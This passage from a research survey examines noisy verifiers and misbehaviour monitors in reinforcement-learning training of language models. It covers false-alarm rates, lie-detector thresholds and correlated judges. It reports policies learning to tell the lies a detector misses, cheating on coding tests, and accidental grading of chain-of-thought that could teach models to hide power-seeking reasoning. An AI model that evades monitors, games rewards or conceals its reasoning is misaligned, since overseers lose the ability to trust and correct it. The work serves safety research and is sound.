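
*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* suggests part of the reason. A wrong label can affect training only if the policy produces an answer that matches it, and a model often repeats the same mistakes. Two datasets with the same share of wrong labels can therefore do very different amounts of harm. But this does not explain why random whole numbers used as references, which a policy would seldom match, did even more damage in Zhu and Kang's experiments.

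Errors on the same question also tend to coincide. The correlation of 0.53 cited earlier comes from *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026), which used almost 25,000 groups of eight answers. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units and 0.69 for answers with square roots. At 0.53, eight answers give only as much information as about 1.7 independent ones, from 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53). The corrected reward is still right on average over all questions, but its noise cancels much more slowly within a group. El Mansouri and colleagues' variance estimate will tend to be too low because it assumes independent errors.

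Gupta and Joshi found no test of either group's corrections against errors that a policy can exploit. There is little reason to expect a correction that uses a single pair of error rates to work, because an accepted output would still always score above a rejected one. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, the verifier accepted every output that contained "python", so such a correction would still have favoured the made-up answers. Re-examining rejected outputs would not have revealed the problem either, because the verifier had accepted the made-up answers.

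### Learning the noise during training

Some methods don't need the error rates in advance. Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025), in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, train a second network, the critic, to predict how likely each level of observed reward is for a given situation and action. The learning algorithm then replaces the observed reward with the most likely level. If an action usually earns 1 but noise sometimes turns that into 0, the critic learns to predict 1 as the most likely level, and the algorithm uses 1 even when it observes 0.

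The method divides the range of rewards into intervals. When the right number of intervals is unknown, it trains several critics with different numbers and chooses one by comparing their prediction errors. It achieved the best score or came within 5% of it in 44 of 48 test settings, while the best earlier method did so in 11.

The critic can use similar situations to estimate that a particular reward was probably wrong, which a correction based on average rates cannot do. But it learns only from the noisy rewards, so it can recover the correct reward only if that reward is also the most common one. If a checker rejects every answer in some format, the critic will learn to predict rejection for that format and repeat the false alarm. Cai and colleagues' re-checking is the closest successor in language-model training. It also updates its estimates during the run, but its second model can identify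 a correct answer that the checker always rejects.

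## How should a monitor's threshold, penalty and review be set?

If someone reviews each flag before it affects the reward, the threshold for flagging should be low enough to catch most bad outputs, because false alarms only take up reviewers' time. If a flag lowers the reward directly, the threshold should be the highest one that still deters the bad behaviour. Both choices depend on how often the monitor flags acceptable outputs, and measuring that rate can take thousands of samples when it is low.

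### Measuring the false-alarm rate

The error rate that matters is the one on the current policy's outputs. According to Gupta and Joshi, almost every published error rate comes from a fixed set of outputs, but the outputs a grader scores during training change as the policy learns. In one study they cite, a weak judge graded medical answers against a rubric, and the share of its newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65% during training. Accuracy on a fixed set also poorly predicts how useful a grader will be. One verifier was far more accurate than a rule checker in offline tests but added only 0.8 points when it supplied the reward.

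Before training, a developer can estimate the false-alarm rate with almost no labelling. If the monitor flags a share q of all outputs, and a share b of them are bad, then

(q − b)/(1 − b) ≤ f ≤ q/(1 − b)

The untrained Qwen3-4B cheated or tried to in only 0.09% of its answers. If a monitor flagged 5.08% of the model's answers, its false-alarm rate would be between 5.0% and 5.1%. The lower limit assumes that the monitor flags every bad answer, and the upper limit that it flags none of them.

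Once training has changed the policy, b is uncertain and someone has to label outputs. Labelling the flagged ones is most efficient. The earlier monitor flags 585 of 10,000 rollouts, 495 of them wrongly. Labelling 200 flagged rollouts would show that about 85% of the flags are wrong, give or take 5 points, so false alarms affect between 4.7% and 5.2% of all rollouts. A random sample of 200 rollouts would contain only about ten false alarms, and the estimate could fall between 2% and 8%.

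Misses are much harder to count this way. Only ten of the other 9,415 rollouts are bad, so a reader would have to read about 940 to find one. A developer will usually have to estimate the hit rate from planted bad outputs, which may not resemble the ones the policy produces.

A clean result on a small sample proves little. A monitor with false-alarm rate f passes n acceptable outputs in a row with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is compatible with seeing no false alarms, at 95% confidence:

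f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a monitor raises no false alarms on 300 acceptable outputs, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 1%. A run of 400 updates with 256 rollouts each produces 102,400 rollouts, so a 1% rate could mean about 1,000 wrongful penalties. Ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 acceptable outputs with no false alarms. The outputs should come from different prompts, because a grader tends to repeat its mistakes across outputs for the same prompt.

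Cundy and Gleave (2025) faced this limit in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They had about 300 examples for setting their detector's threshold. The strictest threshold they could choose gave no false alarms on those examples, but a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% on the full dataset. They estimated that a stricter threshold would have required thousands of examples.

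The same arithmetic applies to each category of output. If 5% of honest programs contain harmless tests, a random sample of 300 includes about 15 of them. Even if the monitor flagged none of the 15, its false-positive rate on such programs could be as high as 18%. Developers therefore need a separate sample for each habit, language or topic they want to protect.

Errors can be concentrated in a few tasks. In Zhang's experiment with weak test suites, the 18 worst of 250 tasks accounted for about half of the wrongly rewarded programs. Those errors were apparent misses rather than false alarms, but a developer whose false alarms were as concentrated could remove about half of them by repairing a few rules.

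Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for training with imperfect verifiers. Most of it also suits monitors. Its main items are:

- the grader's identity, version and settings
- both error rates, or J with a confidence interval, measured on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training
- the pattern of the errors, with misses and false alarms tested separately, and the results of deliberate attempts to fool the grader
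- a trusted measure of performance beside the training reward, for both the final and the best version of the model, over several runs
- results for more than one model family and for each category of problem, with comparison runs that reward random outputs or correct formatting

For a monitor, the trusted measure should also cover habits the task score doesn't measure, such as how often the model writes tests or admits it can't answer.

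### Choosing the threshold

Cundy and Gleave measured how much a strict threshold lowers the hit rate of a lie detector, in this case an activation probe trained to recognise deceptive answers. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful answer and one that contradicted information the model had been given. The table shows the hit rate at each false-alarm rate they aimed for. J is calculated from the two rates.

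| Intended false-alarm rate | Hit rate | J |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 35% | 0.35 |
| 0.1% | about 68% | 0.68 |
| 1% | about 91% | 0.90 |
| 25% | 99.8% | 0.75 |

They then simulated a company whose ordinary labellers prefer lies to truthful answers. Answers flagged by the detector go to a more expensive labeller who recognises lies. An undetected lie scores 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. The researchers trained a reward model on the resulting preferences and used it to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO.

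The policies lied in over 85% of their answers when the detector's hit rate was below about 70% to 75%, and were mostly honest when it was above 90%. With a hit rate h, a lie scores 2(1 − h) − h = 2 − 3h points on average, which is less than the 1 point for the truth whenever h exceeds one third. A hit rate just above one third should therefore have been enough, but the policies learned to tell the kinds of lie that the detector missed, so its average hit rate no longer applied to them.

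The KL penalty and the training algorithm also affected the outcome. At a hit rate of about 68%, a strong KL penalty kept the policy mostly honest, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers. Policies trained with DPO, which learns from a fixed set of paired answers instead of sampling its own, lied less than 25% of the time at realistic hit rates. Cundy and Gleave recommend a hit rate above 90%, a strong KL penalty to an honest model, algorithms that explore less, and a separate monitor that isn't used for labelling.

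The experiment shows the downside of avoiding false alarms, but it could not measure the harm from false alarms themselves, because the expensive labeller corrected every wrongful flag and the dataset had no measure of how useful the honest answers were. If each flag had lowered the reward directly, moving from the 1% setting to the 25% setting would have caught 9 more of every 100 lies and penalised 24 more of every 100 truthful answers.

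Gupta and Joshi note that developers are told both to prioritise precision, for which they cite Plesner and colleagues, and to maximise J, for which they cite Rad and colleagues. Precision here is the share of a verifier's accepted answers that are correct, so it is high when the verifier accepts few wrong answers. Applied to a monitor, the advice to prioritise precision means catching more bad outputs, which agrees with Cundy and Gleave, although it appears to favour strict thresholds.

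There is little evidence for that advice. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on Python problems with a judge model that predicted whether each test would pass. The best validation score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter judge, compared with 90.0% with real tests. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one also accepted more wrong ones. The researchers did only one training run per judge, and each judge graded a different policy's outputs, so they draw no general conclusion about which error is worse.

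Their controlled test could not settle the question either. It applied errors to whole groups at once, rejecting good results at rate f and accepting bad ones at rate m. A group's advantages then stay correct with probability (1 − f)(1 − m), reverse with probability fm, and otherwise all become zero. These probabilities stay the same if f and m are swapped.

The precision of a monitor's flags is also a poor target, because holding it constant requires a lower false-alarm rate as bad outputs become rarer. Suppose a developer wants 90% of flags to be right and the monitor catches 90% of bad outputs. The false-alarm rate must be about 1.1% when 10% of outputs are bad, but 0.01% once the penalty has reduced bad outputs to 0.1%. The developer would have to keep tightening the threshold as training succeeds, until the monitor caught too few bad outputs to deter them.

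When flags lower the reward directly, the earlier deterrence inequality gives a better rule. Among the thresholds that satisfy it, the one with the lowest false-alarm rate does the least harm. With a penalty of 3.0 in the LeetCode environment, J must exceed 0.80, and only the 1% setting in the table does. The developer should leave a wide margin, because Cundy and Gleave's policies became honest only at about twice the break-even hit rate.

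### Checking flags before they count

If N outputs include a share b of bad ones, the number of flags to review is

N × [hb + f(1 − b)]

In Cundy and Gleave's main example, N is 120,000 and half of the answers are lies. With h = 80% and f = 1%, reviewers receive 48,600 answers, of which only 600 are false alarms. If 1% of the answers were lies, more than half of the answers sent to reviewers would be false alarms, but reviewers would receive only 2,148, less than 2% of the total. Finding lies to train the detector on would take more work, since labellers would have to read about 100 answers to find each one.

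The researchers also tried skipping the review, so that every flagged answer scored −1 whether or not it was a lie. With hit rates of 80% to 90%, most policies were still honest. Between 90% and 100%, where false alarms became common, lying increased again, even though honesty still earned a higher average reward. A truthful answer is worth 1 − 2f on average and a lie 2 − 3h, so even at the loosest setting in the table the truth would earn 0.5 and a lie about −1. Cundy and Gleave suggest that penalties on truthful answers gave the reward model extra information about what triggers the detector. They call these results preliminary, and one policy at a hit rate of 95% accounts for much of the rise.

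People can review only a limited number of flags. The monitor that flags 5.85% of rollouts would produce about 6,000 flags in a run of 102,400 rollouts, which would take 200 hours to review at two minutes each. Reflection AI produced more than 100 million outputs while training Beam, and the same monitor would flag almost six million of them. At that scale, the second check has to be automatic, as in TinyV.

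Suppose that a flag counts only if a second monitor with the same error rates also flags the output. If the two monitors' errors are independent, the false-alarm rate falls from f to f², or from 5% to 0.25%. If their errors have a correlation ρ, the probability that both flag an acceptable output is

f² + ρf(1 − f)

and the same formula with h in place of f gives the new hit rate. The table starts from f = 5% and h = 90%, with 1% of outputs bad.

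| Second check | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Precision of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 90% | 15% |
| ρ = 0 | 0.25% | 81% | 77% |
| ρ = 0.07 | 0.58% | 82% | 59% |
| ρ = 0.39 | 2.1% | 85% | 29% |
| ρ = 0.56 | 2.9% | 86% | 23% |

The nonzero correlations come from two studies of judge models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority of 100 human annotators. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. By the calculation used for correlated answers within a group, the nine judges carry as much information as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer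 than one such item. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

Newer models are more accurate, but their errors are even more correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time on a general benchmark, but their errors correlated at 0.56. On a set of safety comparisons, their average accuracy was 71% and the correlation was 0.60. Using a second judge from another company did not help, because frontier judges from different providers shared about as many errors as those from the same provider.

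A good second checker has to be both accurate and different from the first. A frontier judge and a small open-weight judge had a correlation of only 0.07, but the small judges were much less accurate, at 66% on the general benchmark. If a second checker catches 66% of bad outputs and flags 34% of acceptable ones, combining it with the first gives a false-alarm rate of 2.4% and a hit rate of only 60%. The accurate but correlated checker in the last row of the table has almost the same false-alarm rate and catches 86%.

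These studies did not test monitors of training, and the calculation assumes that the measured correlations apply equally to false alarms and hits. Even so, correlation between the checks can determine whether any penalty works. In the earlier example of harmless tests, deterring cheating took a penalty of at least 2.8 points, but the model kept writing tests only if the penalty was below 1.1. Adding an independent second check changes these limits to about 3.0 and 3.4, so a penalty between them works. With a correlation of 0.56, the limits are 2.9 and 1.6, and no penalty works. In this example, a suitable penalty exists only if the correlation is below about 0.07.

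A developer can also reduce the number of reviews by using two thresholds. Outputs with low scores pass, outputs with very high scores count as bad, and only those in between go to review. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* studies such rules for deciding when to act on a weak check and when to defer to a strong one. The upper threshold needs to be set carefully, because outputs showing a harmless habit could score above it and count as bad without review.

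### Penalties, screening, weights and passages

A penalty is suitable when the monitor distinguishes well between good and bad outputs in every category that matters, and the bad behaviour earns enough task reward that it would spread without a penalty. If the monitor often flags acceptable work, screening is more suitable, although it was weaker against cheating in Wong and colleagues' experiments.

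A developer can also reduce a suspicious rollout's weight in the update instead of dropping it. If the weight is one minus the monitor's score, a correct program with an advantage of +1.73 and a score of 0.3 counts for +1.21, while a cheating program with the same advantage and a score of 0.9 counts for +0.17. This helps only if bad outputs tend to score higher than wrongly flagged ones, because outputs with similar scores get similar weights.

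Two results in Gupta and Joshi's survey favour gradual weights over all-or-nothing decisions. In the first, the training labels came from a vote among the model's own answers, after a tool had checked them. Only 25% to 39% of the answers the tool approved were right. Giving approved answers extra weight still beat an ordinary majority vote in all 15 comparisons, while discarding unapproved answers made results worse. In the second, researchers found a direction in a model's internal state that indicated shortcuts, and they reduced the advantage of rollouts that scored high on it. Phi-4-mini's cheating rate fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and the share of coding problems it solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. This method needs access to the model's internals, and the researchers tested it on only one exploit.

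Penalizing only the flagged passage is attractive when the offence has a clear location. If the monitor flags a 40-token test function in a 300-token program, an ordinary penalty discourages all 300 tokens, while a penalty on the passage discourages only those 40. The test function still receives the penalty every time the monitor wrongly flags it.

The closest evidence comes from process reward models, which score each step of a solution. When one such model supplied the reward, 43% of the policy's gain in reward disappeared after researchers rephrased the policy's responses, which means much of the gain had come from style. In another experiment, using a process reward model as the reward for whole answers reduced accuracy on school mathematics from 71% to 31%. Using it only when every rollout in a group had failed avoided this drop. It may therefore be safest to use scores for single passages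 only where the main reward provides no information.

### Keeping a monitor out of training

The false alarms of a monitor that only reports what it finds take up reviewers' attention but do not change the policy, because the monitor's output is not used in training. Such a monitor also remains a fairer test of the trained policy than one used in training, because the policy has not adapted to it.

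The argument is strongest for monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, found that a simple monitor built on GPT-4o detected reward hacking much better when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs. Penalising the reasoning could destroy that advantage. OpenAI explains elsewhere that its models learn to treat the reasoning as a private space where they can think anything without punishment.

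Keeping a model's reasoning out of its reward takes care. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that it had accidentally given some of its graders the reasoning they were supposed to ignore. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes the findings. OpenAI discovered the problem when it built a system to scan past training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the training rollouts. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar errors at Anthropic, one of which exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function and affected three models.

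OpenAI concluded that the accident had probably done little damage. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the rewards the graders gave, and a score for how well monitors could read the models' reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected stages. OpenAI also repeated GPT-5.4 Instant's training without the error and got the same score, but it did not repeat GPT-5.4 Thinking's training. In separate experiments, it deliberately graded reasoning, usually on more samples than the accident had affected, and the properties it measured did not change substantially.

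Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that saw an early draft, mostly agreed, judging that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. But the measurements could not exclude a small, narrow effect. Graders with slightly different instructions might disagree in 3% of cases anyway, which would hide a 1% change caused by the reasoning.

Redwood Research's review describes a hypothetical case in which a model mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, and the grader penalizes only those. The penalty would reach 15 rollouts in a million (the review gives 150, apparently by mistake). The model could learn to stop mentioning such goals without changing the general monitoring score. Redwood Research thought it unlikely, at perhaps 3%, that the training had suppressed such evidence, and noted that OpenAI's staff may have read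 enough rollouts to rule this out.

In that case, the grader would have penalised candour, which the developer wants to keep. Candid reasoning earns no task reward, so even a rare penalty could remove it, and its removal would make the model look better. A general score is the wrong test for this loss, and Redwood Research would like OpenAI to repeat its experiments on properties more like candour.

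Leaving the monitor out of the reward is only a partial safeguard. Redwood Research points out that training on outputs alone can also change a model's reasoning, and that a new model trained on older models' outputs may inherit their habits. Redwood thinks these effects could plausibly matter more than the small amount of accidental grading.

A developer who uses one monitor for training and another for detection should choose two that make different mistakes, or the second will overlook the same things as the first. The detection monitor can also have a much stricter threshold, which leaves almost no false alarms to investigate, because it only has to catch a few cheats to show that cheating has begun. If cheating has spread to 1% of rollouts, five updates of 256 rollouts contain about 13 cheats. A monitor that catches only 35% of cheats has less than a 1% chance of missing all 13 if its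 misses are independent, though that hit rate was far too low for training in Cundy and Gleave's experiment.
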